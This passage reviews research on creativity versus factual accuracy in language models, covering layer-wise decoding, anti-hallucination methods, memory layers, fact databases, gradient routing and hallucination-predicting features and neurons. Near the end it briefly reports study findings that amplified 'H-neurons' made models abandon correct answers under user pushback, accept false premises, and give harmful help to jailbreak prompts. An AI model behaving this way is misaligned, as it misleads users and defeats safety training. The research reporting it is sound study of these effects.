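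The researchers say that the apparent entanglement might be an artefact of how they measure importance. The cut-off is sharp, so if $\rho$ is 10%, the selection excludes a weight that ranks in the top 10% for the exam questions and keeps one that ranks just below. Twenty questions are also a small sample of such a broad exam. More fundamentally, leaving a weight unchanged doesn't protect what it does, because every layer reads from the same residual stream. Amplifying other weights changes the protected weights' inputs, which could lower accuracy even if the two abilities used separate weights.

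The experiment also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen weights, so general disruption to the model could have caused the loss of accuracy. MathNeuro reportedly improved mathematics without lowering MMLU scores, which is one reason to doubt this explanation. However, *CreativityNeuro* used the settings that gave the best word lists, regardless of their effect on accuracy. Weaker settings might have kept much of the gain with a smaller loss of accuracy.

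Finally, MMLU tests more than recall. Many of its questions require calculation or reasoning, and all of them supply the possible answers. Merullo and colleagues' loss-curvature edit harmed arithmetic and recall but left logic intact, which shows that the abilities such an exam tests can decline separately. A loss of three points could therefore come from forgotten facts, worse arithmetic or trouble following the format. Short questions without answer options, like those in PopQA, would test recall more directly. This method failed to separate divergent thinking from exam performance, but a better one might succeed.

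### Varied answers from each layer

He et al. looked for a trade-off between creativity and accuracy without changing any weights. They stopped the computation early and generated answers from the vector at an intermediate layer, much as the logit lens decodes words from such a vector. They tested this on trivia questions across the layers of four Llama models.

For every layer, they calculated the share of wrong answers, $S_H$, and the number of distinct correct answers, which they call creativity. They rescaled the second number so that the lowest layer scored 0 and the highest scored 1. With $S_C$ as the rescaled number, the balance score is

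$$S_{\text{balance}} = 0.5\,S_C + 0.5\,(1 - S_H).$$

Suppose a model's least varied layer averages 0.5 distinct correct answers and its most varied layer, A, averages 2.5. The table compares A with another layer, B.

| Invented data | Distinct correct answers | $S_C$ | Wrong answers | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2.5 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Layer B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.55 |

Layer A scores higher even though it is wrong twice as often. If the weights were 0.4 for creativity and 0.6 for accuracy, layer A would score 0.52 and layer B 0.56. Which layer is best therefore depends on a choice about how much accuracy matters, and equal weights have no special justification.

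He and colleagues found that variety and errors tended to rise together. Sampling at a higher temperature increased both, and the largest model, Llama 2 13B, had the most varied answers and a high error rate. They conclude that creativity always comes with hallucination, although their creativity score counts only recalled facts. Some of the variety may be the same fact worded differently, because they treated two correct answers as distinct if their similarity fell below 0.8. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" could therefore count as two answers.

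The researchers also claim that the best balance between creativity and accuracy tends to come from early layers, particularly in larger models, because later layers make the output more conservative. The best layer was the 4th in Llama 3.2 1B, the 8th of 32 in Llama 2 7B and about the 4th of 40 in Llama 2 13B, but the 30th of 32 in Llama 3 8B. They still recommend stopping earlier in Llama 3 8B, because stopping at layer 30 saves little computation. They suggest layer 8 in one part of the paper and layer 6 in another.

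Saving computation is a reasonable aim, but it is separate from finding where accuracy and variety are best balanced. On that question, Llama 3 8B is a clear exception, and the other three models are too few to establish a pattern with size. He and colleagues also say they used speculative decoding, in which early layers draft the text and later layers normally check it, so later layers may have helped to produce the answers attributed to early ones.

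The researchers suggest that early layers might also help with stories and poems. But they tested only questions with known answers, and they acknowledge that their definition of creativity leaves out originality in open-ended tasks.

### The argument that a trade-off is unavoidable

A stronger claim is that no model can escape the conflict. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe creativity and factuality as fundamentally at odds, and express this with an equation:

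$$A + \alpha C = \kappa$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is creativity, $\alpha$ is the weight given to creativity, and $\kappa$ is the model's total capacity. Because $\kappa$ is fixed, any increase in creativity of $dC$ must change accuracy by

$$dA = -\alpha\, dC.$$

The second equation follows from the first, but Mohsin and colleagues offer the first as a natural framework and don't derive it from how language models work. The first equation assumes the trade-off it is meant to explain. It also assumes that every model already uses all of its capacity. If capacity were only an upper limit ($A + \alpha C \leq \kappa$), a model below the limit could increase both $A$ and $C$, and the trade-off would apply only to models that had reached it.

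The paper proves that language models must make mistakes. For example, given any list of models that a computer could generate, the paper constructs a set of correct answers on which each model fails at least once. These proofs don't involve creativity, so a model could be bound to make some errors without making more when it writes something original.

Mohsin and colleagues give two further arguments that creativity and factual accuracy conflict. The first is that improvisation requires hallucination. They argue that a model that produced only text from its training data would never hallucinate, but it would never write anything new either. To be original, a model has to give some probability to text it has never seen, and some of that text will be false.

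Neither half of this argument is convincing. The paper itself puts the share of demonstrably false claims in common web data at 2–3%, so a model that only repeated its training data would still repeat errors. New text also doesn't have to be false. A model can describe a heron standing on the roof of a post van without asserting that this happened, and it can explain a familiar fact through a new comparison.

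The other argument starts from the two reasons a model can be uncertain about the next word: it lacks a fact, or many continuations would be equally good. Sampling an unlikely word is risky in the first case and harmless in the second. Mohsin and colleagues say that models have no explicit way to distinguish the two, so a setting that makes stories more varied also makes factual answers less reliable. This is the most persuasive part of their case, but the conflict comes from using one setting for everything. A system that could detect which kind of uncertainty was present could treat the two differently, so the conflict is a practical difficulty rather than a necessary limit.

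### Three ways to reduce hallucination

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that other researchers had developed to reduce hallucination, using Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They expected creativity to fall, as it would if accuracy and creativity always traded off at a fixed rate.

In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers them, and then revises the draft. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) picks each word by taking the final layer's scores for possible next words and subtracting an early layer's scores. This favors words whose scores rise in the later layers, on the theory that factual knowledge shows up there. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

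The researchers measured creativity in programming and in stories. The programming test, NeoCoder, has 199 competition problems and gradually forbids common techniques. Its measure of divergent thinking is the share of techniques in a model's program that none of about 30 human solutions used:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{|T \setminus H|}{|T|},$$

where $T$ is the set of techniques in the program and $H$ is the set in the human solutions. If a program uses four techniques and people had used three of them, it scores 0.25. In the story test, CS4, a model revises a story to meet up to 39 requirements. The measure there is the variety of phrases, calculated from the proportion of two-, three- and four-word sequences that don't repeat.

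The table gives the approximate change in these scores relative to the unmodified model.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% in Llama 1B, +2 to +4% in Llama 8B and Qwen, −3 to +2% in Mistral | +5 to +8% in Llama, +2% in Mistral |
| DoLa | Mostly −0.5 to −2.5% | −8% in Llama 1B, −2 to −3% in Llama 8B and Mistral |
| Retrieval | Mixed, between −5% and +3% | Not tested |

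None of the methods had a consistent effect on convergent thinking, which covered whether programs were correct and obeyed the restrictions, and whether stories were coherent and met the requirements.

Retrieval may have had little effect because the documents were unsuitable. The programming problems are written as short narratives, while the collection consisted mainly of tutorials, documentation and code. For Chain of Verification, Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions makes a model consider alternatives instead of committing to its first idea. They didn't test this explanation separately, so any opportunity to revise might have had the same effect.

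These opposite results are hard to reconcile with the fixed-sum equation. The equation fits the DoLa result, where a method meant to raise accuracy lowered divergent thinking, but not the Chain of Verification result, where divergent thinking rose. Explaining that rise by saying that the extra drafting and checking increased the model's capacity $\kappa$ would make the equation untestable, because $\kappa$ could be said to rise whenever both scores do. It seems more likely that each method has its own side effects, which depend on how it works.

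However, Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity but not hallucination, so their study doesn't show that Chain of Verification made these models more accurate on these tasks. This is a serious gap in the case against a fixed trade-off, which relies partly on earlier evidence that the method reduces hallucination elsewhere.

The creativity measures are also narrow. A program doesn't have to work to score highly on divergence, so strange but useless code would raise the score. He and colleagues' measure, by contrast, excludes every wrong answer. The story score rises when there is less repetition, so a method could raise it just by making stories shorter. Most of the changes are only a few per cent, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

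### Do creative layers exist?

Banerjee and colleagues thought that DoLa might suppress creativity because the early layers it subtracts contain more exploratory ideas. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether a program would score highly on divergence, and the probes on early layers predicted this best. But they recorded the activations after giving the model roughly the first 40% of each program. An unusual technique could already be visible in that text, so the probes may have detected the technique itself rather than anything about how the model comes up with one.

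The researchers then tried to reverse DoLa's effect. They selected the five layers that best predicted divergence and the five that predicted it worst. When the model chose each word, they added the first group's predictions to the usual DoLa score and subtracted the second group's. This raised divergent thinking in Llama and Qwen without lowering convergent thinking, a promising result because it suggests that the two are at least partly independent. But it doesn't concern factual recall, and the researchers don't mention trying five layers chosen at random. Probes trained on Llama's programs also failed to improve Qwen until the researchers retrained them on Qwen's own.

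*CreativityNeuro* points to a different part of the network, the later layers. On average, amplifying the selected weights in roughly the last half of the layers reproduced the whole improvement in word lists. Starting from the first layer, the researchers had to include 78% of the layers to get nearly the same effect. The best single layers recovered only 50% to 72% of the improvement.

So the two studies associate creativity with opposite ends of the network, and the best layer in He and colleagues' study could be near either end. These results may be compatible, because listing unrelated nouns, choosing unusual programming techniques and giving varied trivia answers are different tasks. Probing also supports a different kind of claim than amplifying weights does. But none of these studies has found a set of layers that produces creativity in general. Amplifying the "creative layers" from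 one study might not affect the kind of creativity measured in another.

### Training for both

The experiments above modify models that are already trained. Developers have more freedom during training, but training for creativity alone seems to have a drawback. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trains models to make creative associations. It reports that creative diversity can trade off against precision, and warns against using these models where factual accuracy is critical.

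In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to train for creativity and accuracy at once. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. They measured accuracy by whether a summary or answer stayed faithful to a supplied source, so the experiment doesn't test factual recall.

The team first trained a judge model to find passages that the source doesn't support, and also to compare the quality of two pieces of writing. They then combined its two ratings so that good writing earned nothing unless the answer was faithful:

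$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{writing}} & \text{if the judge finds no unsupported text} \\ -\,\text{share of the text that is unsupported} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An elegant summary with one invented detail therefore scores below a dull but faithful one. Training began with 95% creative-writing prompts and gradually shifted to 95% prompts that tested faithfulness. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of responses with unsupported content, and a higher writing score is better.

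| Training | Summaries | Answers to questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 |
| Writing only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 |
| Average of the two ratings | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 |

Training only on writing made the model produce unsupported summaries more than three times as often as before, and training only on faithfulness made it a worse writer. HARPO improved on the original model in all three columns, as did training on a simple average of the two ratings, so the original model evidently had room to improve in both abilities. HARPO also improved both abilities in the other four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

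A developer can improve both creative writing and faithfulness up to a point, but beyond it has to choose between them. HARPO wrote much less well than the model trained only on writing, and its summaries were slightly less faithful than those of the model trained only on faithfulness. The order of training also mattered. Training on faithfulness first and creative writing second raised the writing score to 34.30, but it also raised the share of unsupported summaries to 9.64%, which is worse than before any training.

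Some of that conflict may be due more to length than to creativity. The model trained only on writing gave longer and longer responses, while the one trained only on faithfulness gave shorter ones. A single unsupported passage counts against a whole response, so a long summary has more chances to fail. The harm also doesn't extend to every task, since training for writing alone slightly reduced unsupported content in answers to questions.

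Yu and colleagues used the same judge to train the model and to measure its faithfulness. The model may partly have learned to avoid what this judge flags, which would make its summaries look more faithful than they are. They also ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table, such as the one between HARPO and the simple average on question answering, may not be meaningful.

*CREATE* (2026) is a benchmark that measures creativity and factual accuracy in the same output. Models link concepts through chains of relations, and score higher for chains that are good and differ from one another. A chain can be inventive even if one of its links is false, so the researchers recalculated the scores with increasingly strict accuracy requirements. With no such requirement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, followed by GPT-5.5, with the open model gpt-oss-120b close behind. When only entirely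 factual chains counted, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still led, but the open models fell far behind because much of their apparent creativity depended on false links. The results still show some conflict between creativity and accuracy, since GPT-5 was more accurate than Sonnet 4.6 but less creative.

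## Can a model be built with its facts in a separate part?

Interpretability researchers usually search a trained model for the weights that hold its facts. A developer can instead decide before training where the facts will go, either by giving the model a separate store for them or by controlling which weights learn from which text. A researcher could then switch off the store, or delete the weights that learned the facts, to see what the model can still do without them.

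A design like this can show that facts and other abilities don't have to share weights, but not that they are separate in ordinary models. *CreativityNeuro* failed to separate divergent thinking from exam knowledge in finished models that hadn't been trained to keep the two apart, so its result doesn't rule out building a model that does.

### How a memory layer selects its entries

Ordinary MLP layers work somewhat like key–value memories, but a large share of their neurons can be active at once. A memory layer has far more entries and uses only a few for each token. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) replaces some MLP layers with memory layers in models built like Meta's Llama.

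For each token, the layer computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with all its keys. It keeps the $k$ keys that match best, converts their scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of their values:

$$I = \text{top-}k(Kq), \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\,q), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i$$

The rows of $K$ are the keys, and $I$ is the set of selected entries. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the best scores for "Beats Music" are 4 and 3. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and every other entry contributes nothing. Training adjusts the keys and values like any other parameters, but each token changes only the entries selected for it.

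Comparing a query with a million keys would be slow, so Berges and colleagues use a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019). The layer splits the query in half and compares each half with its own list of 1,024 half-keys. Any half-key from one list can pair with any from the other, so 2,048 comparisons cover about a million full keys. A pair's score is the sum of its two halves' scores, so the best pairs always come from the best half-keys.

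The table shows results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters before the researchers added anything to it. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual recall, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
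| 1 million memory entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| 64 million memory entries | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, for comparison | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

Memory helped most with facts, and there it helped much more than a similar number of parameters in a mixture of experts. In a larger test, Berges and colleagues added 64 billion memory parameters to a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's TriviaQA score rose from 63.6 to 68.2, while its score rose by 1.8 points on one programming test and fell by 2.0 on another.

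The researchers never switched the memory off, so these results don't show which facts it holds. Nothing in the training stops the other weights from learning facts, or the memory from learning other things. Performance also got worse when the researchers replaced more than about three MLP layers with memory, so the memory couldn't do everything that MLP layers do.

### Looking up short phrases

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a store called Engram, developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram chooses its entries using only the last two or three tokens of the text, whereas a memory layer chooses them by comparing vectors. A fixed formula converts those tokens into row numbers in several large tables, and Engram joins the corresponding rows into one vector.

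The same phrase always leads to the same rows, even when its meaning depends on context. The module therefore compares what it retrieved with the residual stream $h$, which reflects the earlier text, and calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, W_V e$$

Here $e$ is the retrieved vector, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The formula leaves out a small smoothing step. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ falls towards zero and the retrieved vector contributes little.

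The researchers trained two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each, of which 3.8 billion are active for any token. In one, they reduced the number of specialised experts per layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram. The model with Engram scored only slightly higher on direct recall, with 19.4% against 19.2% on PopQA and 50.7% against 48.8% on TriviaQA. It gained more on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 55.9% against 50.9%.

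Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model spends several early layers assembling a familiar name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens. A table lookup saves that work and leaves more layers for reasoning. As evidence, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model. The gate also opens for set phrases such as "By the way", so Engram stores pieces of ordinary language as well as names.

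They then switched Engram off in the trained model. Scores fell to 29–44% of their original values on factual tests and to 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the model stores its knowledge mainly in Engram.

That is one of the largest selective losses in any of this research, but if Engram mainly recognises names, a model without it might still have the facts in its experts and be unable to retrieve them. The other model answered nearly as many TriviaQA questions without a table, so experts can evidently store such facts. Cheng and colleagues also don't compare the loss with the effect of removing experts totalling 5.7 billion parameters. They concentrate on recall and reading because these gave the clearest results, and warn that suddenly removing Engram could add noise to tasks that mix several abilities.

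### A block of weights for each topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple aimed to separate rare knowledge from common knowledge. They wanted small models that could run on a phone and load only the knowledge they needed. They sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 clusters, divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels.

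In the main experiments, every cluster in the top three levels had its own block of extra MLP neurons. When the model receives a question, a separate program finds the closest cluster at each level and attaches those three blocks to the main network. If a block at level $l$ has $s_l$ parameters, then

$$\text{fetched} = s_1 + s_2 + s_3, \qquad \text{whole bank} = 16\,s_1 + 16^2 s_2 + 16^3 s_3.$$

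The fetched blocks add 18 million parameters, from a bank of 4.6 billion, to a main network of 160 million. Each block is trained only on documents about related topics, which should protect rare facts from being overwritten.

Pouransari and colleagues compared the fetched blocks with a generic block of the same size that the model uses for every topic. This is a better control than removing the store, because the number of active parameters stays the same. The table gives average accuracy on two groups of tests, which the researchers sorted by how much specific knowledge they require.

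| Main network | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 47.9 | 48.7 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410 million | 55.5 | 56.1 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4 | 64.5 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

The fetched topic blocks raised scores on specific knowledge by 3.6 to 4.6 points and on common knowledge by less than one point, so their effect was fairly selective. But the main network clearly still holds many facts, as the researchers intended, because in the largest model it scored 51.3% on specific knowledge without the blocks. Some of the specific-knowledge tests, such as PIQA, also require common sense.

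A narrower test had a larger effect. With its blocks available, the 410-million-parameter model named the atomic numbers of chemical elements with 70% accuracy. When the researchers cut off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, accuracy fell to 20%. A developer could use this to remove a topic, which is different from removing factual recall. The documents are clustered by topic, whether or not they are factual, so blocks trained on web pages that contain fantasy stories would presumably learn something about writing fantasy.

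### Keeping facts in a database

Limited-memory language models go further and discourage the network from learning certain facts at all. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to mark facts throughout Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth. This gave them a database of 54.6 million facts. They then trained new models on the marked text, leaving the facts themselves out of the training loss:

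$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$M$ contains the positions of the marked facts. The model can read Napoleon's date of birth and use it to predict later words, but training never rewards it for predicting the date. Instead, it learns to write a database query at that point. When the model is used, the database returns the answer and the model continues the text.

The researchers asked a model with 382 million parameters to write short biographies and measured the share of claims in them that a trusted source supported (FactScore). The model scored 31.9%, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 14.0%. The two did about equally well on language understanding.

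*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team at Cornell, replaced the written query with the model's own final-layer vector. The database grew to about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and the team also tested one with 2.2 billion. When the team rebuilt the earlier type of model as a baseline, it again wrote more accurate biographies than an ordinary model (22.9% against 10.0%), but its lead in completing factual statements shrank to about one point.

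The next table is for a newer model with 360 million parameters, trained on educational web pages.

| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (difficult short questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

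Any model that gets answers from a database will do worse without it, so the drop that Feldman and colleagues report when they switch the database off is weak evidence that knowledge has moved out of the weights. Comparing the network without its database to an ordinary model is more informative. On TriviaQA and T-REx, the network without its database recalled far fewer facts than the ordinary one, so the training kept some facts out of the weights. It still completed a third of the T-REx statements, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models also retain some facts. On PopQA the two networks were almost equal, mostly because a small ordinary model stores few obscure facts.

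Only the biography test here involves writing at any length. When the model wrote without its database, a larger share of its claims was true than in the ordinary model's biographies. This may be because it wrote vaguer biographies, with fewer names and dates to get wrong, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

Facts are also easy to remove from these models. Both teams tested this with facts about invented authors, and deleting the relevant database entries removed the facts without lowering general performance. Of all these designs, this one gives the clearest control over individual facts, but only those that the annotation marked.

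### Choosing which weights learn from which text

A developer can also leave out the lookup store and control the training process directly. Training normally works backwards from each prediction error and adjusts all the weights that contributed to it. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, restricts those adjustments for chosen pieces of text. If $a$ is the output of some component, the method replaces it with

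$$a' = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\text{stop}(a),$$

where "stop" passes the value forward but blocks the training signal on its way back. The value of $a'$ always equals $a$, so the model's prediction stays the same. When $m$ is 1, the weights behind $a$ learn as usual, and when $m$ is 0 no signal reaches them through $a$.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they hadn't routed there. They call this absorption. It matters in practice because nobody can label every sentence about a topic, and absorption can capture related text that was left unlabeled.

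They tested removal on a much smaller model, with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to make the model bad at stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up 20% of the training data, and leave it good at the rest. The researchers added extra neurons to some layers and, on selected words in the forest stories, slowed or reversed learning in the original neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair general damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this worked better than every alternative they tried, including training a new model without the labelled stories. Absorption would explain the advantage, since the new model would still learn from the unlabelled forest stories.

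*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) isolates word-for-word memorization rather than a topic. It divides each MLP layer into ordinary shared neurons and a pool of memorization neurons. A given passage activates the same small set of memorization neurons each time it appears in training, so its exact wording can be stored there. After training, the developer discards the pool. Ordinary models predict passages they have seen repeatedly almost perfectly, but models trained this way predicted them much less well across a range of model sizes.

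The method depends on recognising repeated passages. It isolated memorization less effectively when half of the repetitions activated the wrong neurons, and it failed when each passage activated too large a share of the pool. Widely known facts create a similar problem because they appear in many different passages. The name of Australia's capital would probably be stored in the shared neurons, so discarding the pool would not remove it. Common facts also largely survived Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit.

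### Writing without the store

None of the experiments above tested how well a model writes original stories with its store reduced or removed. Berges and colleagues left all long-form writing to future work. Gradient routing and memorization sinks come closest, since researchers tested both on models trained on children's stories. But the gradient routing experiment removed forests as a subject for stories, and the memorization sinks experiment measured how well the model predicted passages it had already seen.

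The models with external databases might write poor stories even with the database on, because they have fewer than 400 million parameters and learned from encyclopedia articles or educational web pages. The 26.7-billion-parameter Engram model is a better candidate for this test, because its developers can already switch off the table and have shown that recall collapses when they do. They could have it write stories with the table on and off, then ask people to rate the stories for originality and coherence. To check whether removing any parameters would do similar damage, they could repeat the test after removing an equal number from the experts. Some loss of quality is likely whatever the answer, since the table also supplies familiar names and phrases that stories use.

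Gradient routing could provide a cleaner test. Feldman and colleagues annotated the factual parts of 90 billion tokens of text, so a developer could route those parts to a set of added neurons and also train the model on fiction. If factual recall and storytelling can be separated, deleting the added neurons should reduce recall much more than it reduces the quality of invented stories. Absorption could help by drawing facts that the annotation missed into the added neurons, but it could also draw in the names and places that make a story convincing.

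## Can a model's internal signals show when it is recalling and when it is making something up?

A developer who can't rebuild a model around a separate store of facts could still try to detect from its activations whether it is recalling or inventing, and show users the result. A correlation that holds on new text is enough for this. Researchers have found several signals that predict wrong answers to factual questions much better than chance. But these signals respond to unfamiliar names or likely mistakes rather than to invention itself, and the experiments behind them didn't include story writing.

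### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some of the signals concern whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to look for these signals in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about films, songs, cities and basketball players. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and discarded the rest.

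They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score,

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that worked for names in general, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types. The best ones were in the middle layers.

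Reversing the subtraction finds features that respond to unknown names. The top one in Gemma 2 2B was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a supposed Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Such features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

Manipulating the features could change whether a model answered. Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Altering the weights so that no component could write to that feature's direction made it decline far fewer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but amplifying the "known" feature made it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

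Ferrando and colleagues pushed the model's activations by about twice the usual length of the whole residual stream vector. When Che and Li kept the "unknown" feature within its ordinary range, it had hardly any effect on refusals, so it may not normally control them. The feature can still serve as an indicator, because that only requires it to distinguish known names from unknown ones.

The "unknown" feature is also plausibly linked to the recall pathway, in which late attention heads extract the answer from the subject's position. Ferrando and colleagues found that such heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and that steering with the feature reduced this attention even for famous names.

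When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly, with questions of the form "Are you sure you know the movie…?", it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Its activations therefore contained information that didn't reliably show up in its answers.

### How a familiar name can lead to an invention

Lindsey and colleagues reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to VentureBeat, which quotes the researchers, Claude has "default" circuits that make it decline to answer questions. When it recognises the subject, other features inhibit those circuits and let it respond.

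This arrangement works well for very famous subjects and completely obscure ones, but a half-familiar name can lead the model to make up an answer. Suppose a novelist's name appeared often enough in the training data for the model to recognise it, but the model never learned where she was born. Recognising the name suppresses the refusal, so the model has to name a town. If it has components that promote towns in general, like the ones Chughtai and colleagues found for countries, it will probably produce a plausible town with no sign of doubt. Lindsey and colleagues use the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of a name that may be familiar enough to trigger this.

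A familiarity indicator would fail in this case because it would correctly mark the novelist as familiar even though the model guessed her birthplace. Hallucinations are usually claims about a subject, and the indicator only shows whether the subject itself is familiar. A name can also be familiar without belonging to anyone real, as Yona and colleagues' entity cells for Thor and Scooby-Doo suggest.

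Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of uncertainty about the whole question. They took questions that the chat version of Gemma 2B had answered, rightly or wrongly, and examined its activations just before the answer. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

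In ordinary text, the same feature was active on sentences about undisclosed information, such as one reporting that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It would presumably also be active while the model wrote a detective story in which nobody had yet found the killer, even though the model itself would not be uncertain about anything.

### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict hallucination from individual neurons in the MLP layers. They asked six models trivia questions, sampled ten answers to each, and kept only the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time. This gave them 1,000 questions of each kind. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the actual answer, so that phrases like "The answer is" wouldn't dilute the signal.

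For each neuron $j$, they calculated its share of the layer's output at those words,

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. They trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from a weighted sum of these shares, with a penalty on the size of the weights:

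$$p = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_j \theta_j c_j\Bigr), \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

This type of penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is wrong, are the H-neurons. They made up 0.001% to 0.035% of all neurons, depending on the model. Gemma-3-4B has about 35 H-neurons among the 348,160 neurons in its MLP layers.

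The researchers tested the classifiers on new trivia questions, biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures a medicine with a made-up name. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models. The figures in brackets are the results for an equal number of random neurons. Guessing would give 50% on the trivia and biomedical questions.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Nonexistent things |
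|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifiers learned only from trivia, so their results on biomedical questions are encouraging. In Llama-3.1-8B, H-neurons did worse than random neurons on questions about nonexistent things, although Gao and colleagues describe H-neurons as better in every setting. In the largest model, a tiny random sample of neurons predicted errors on trivia with 68% accuracy, so the signal must be spread over many neurons.

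To find out what the H-neurons do, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises in questions, such as that cats have feathers, and false information in the prompt. They were also more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected, and to give harmful help in response to prompts designed to defeat their safety training.

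The effects were modest. Averaged over the four tests, the compliance rate rose with a slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, tripling the neurons' activity would add five or six points. In some models, compliance with false premises fell at intermediate strengths. The researchers don't report scaling random neurons for comparison.

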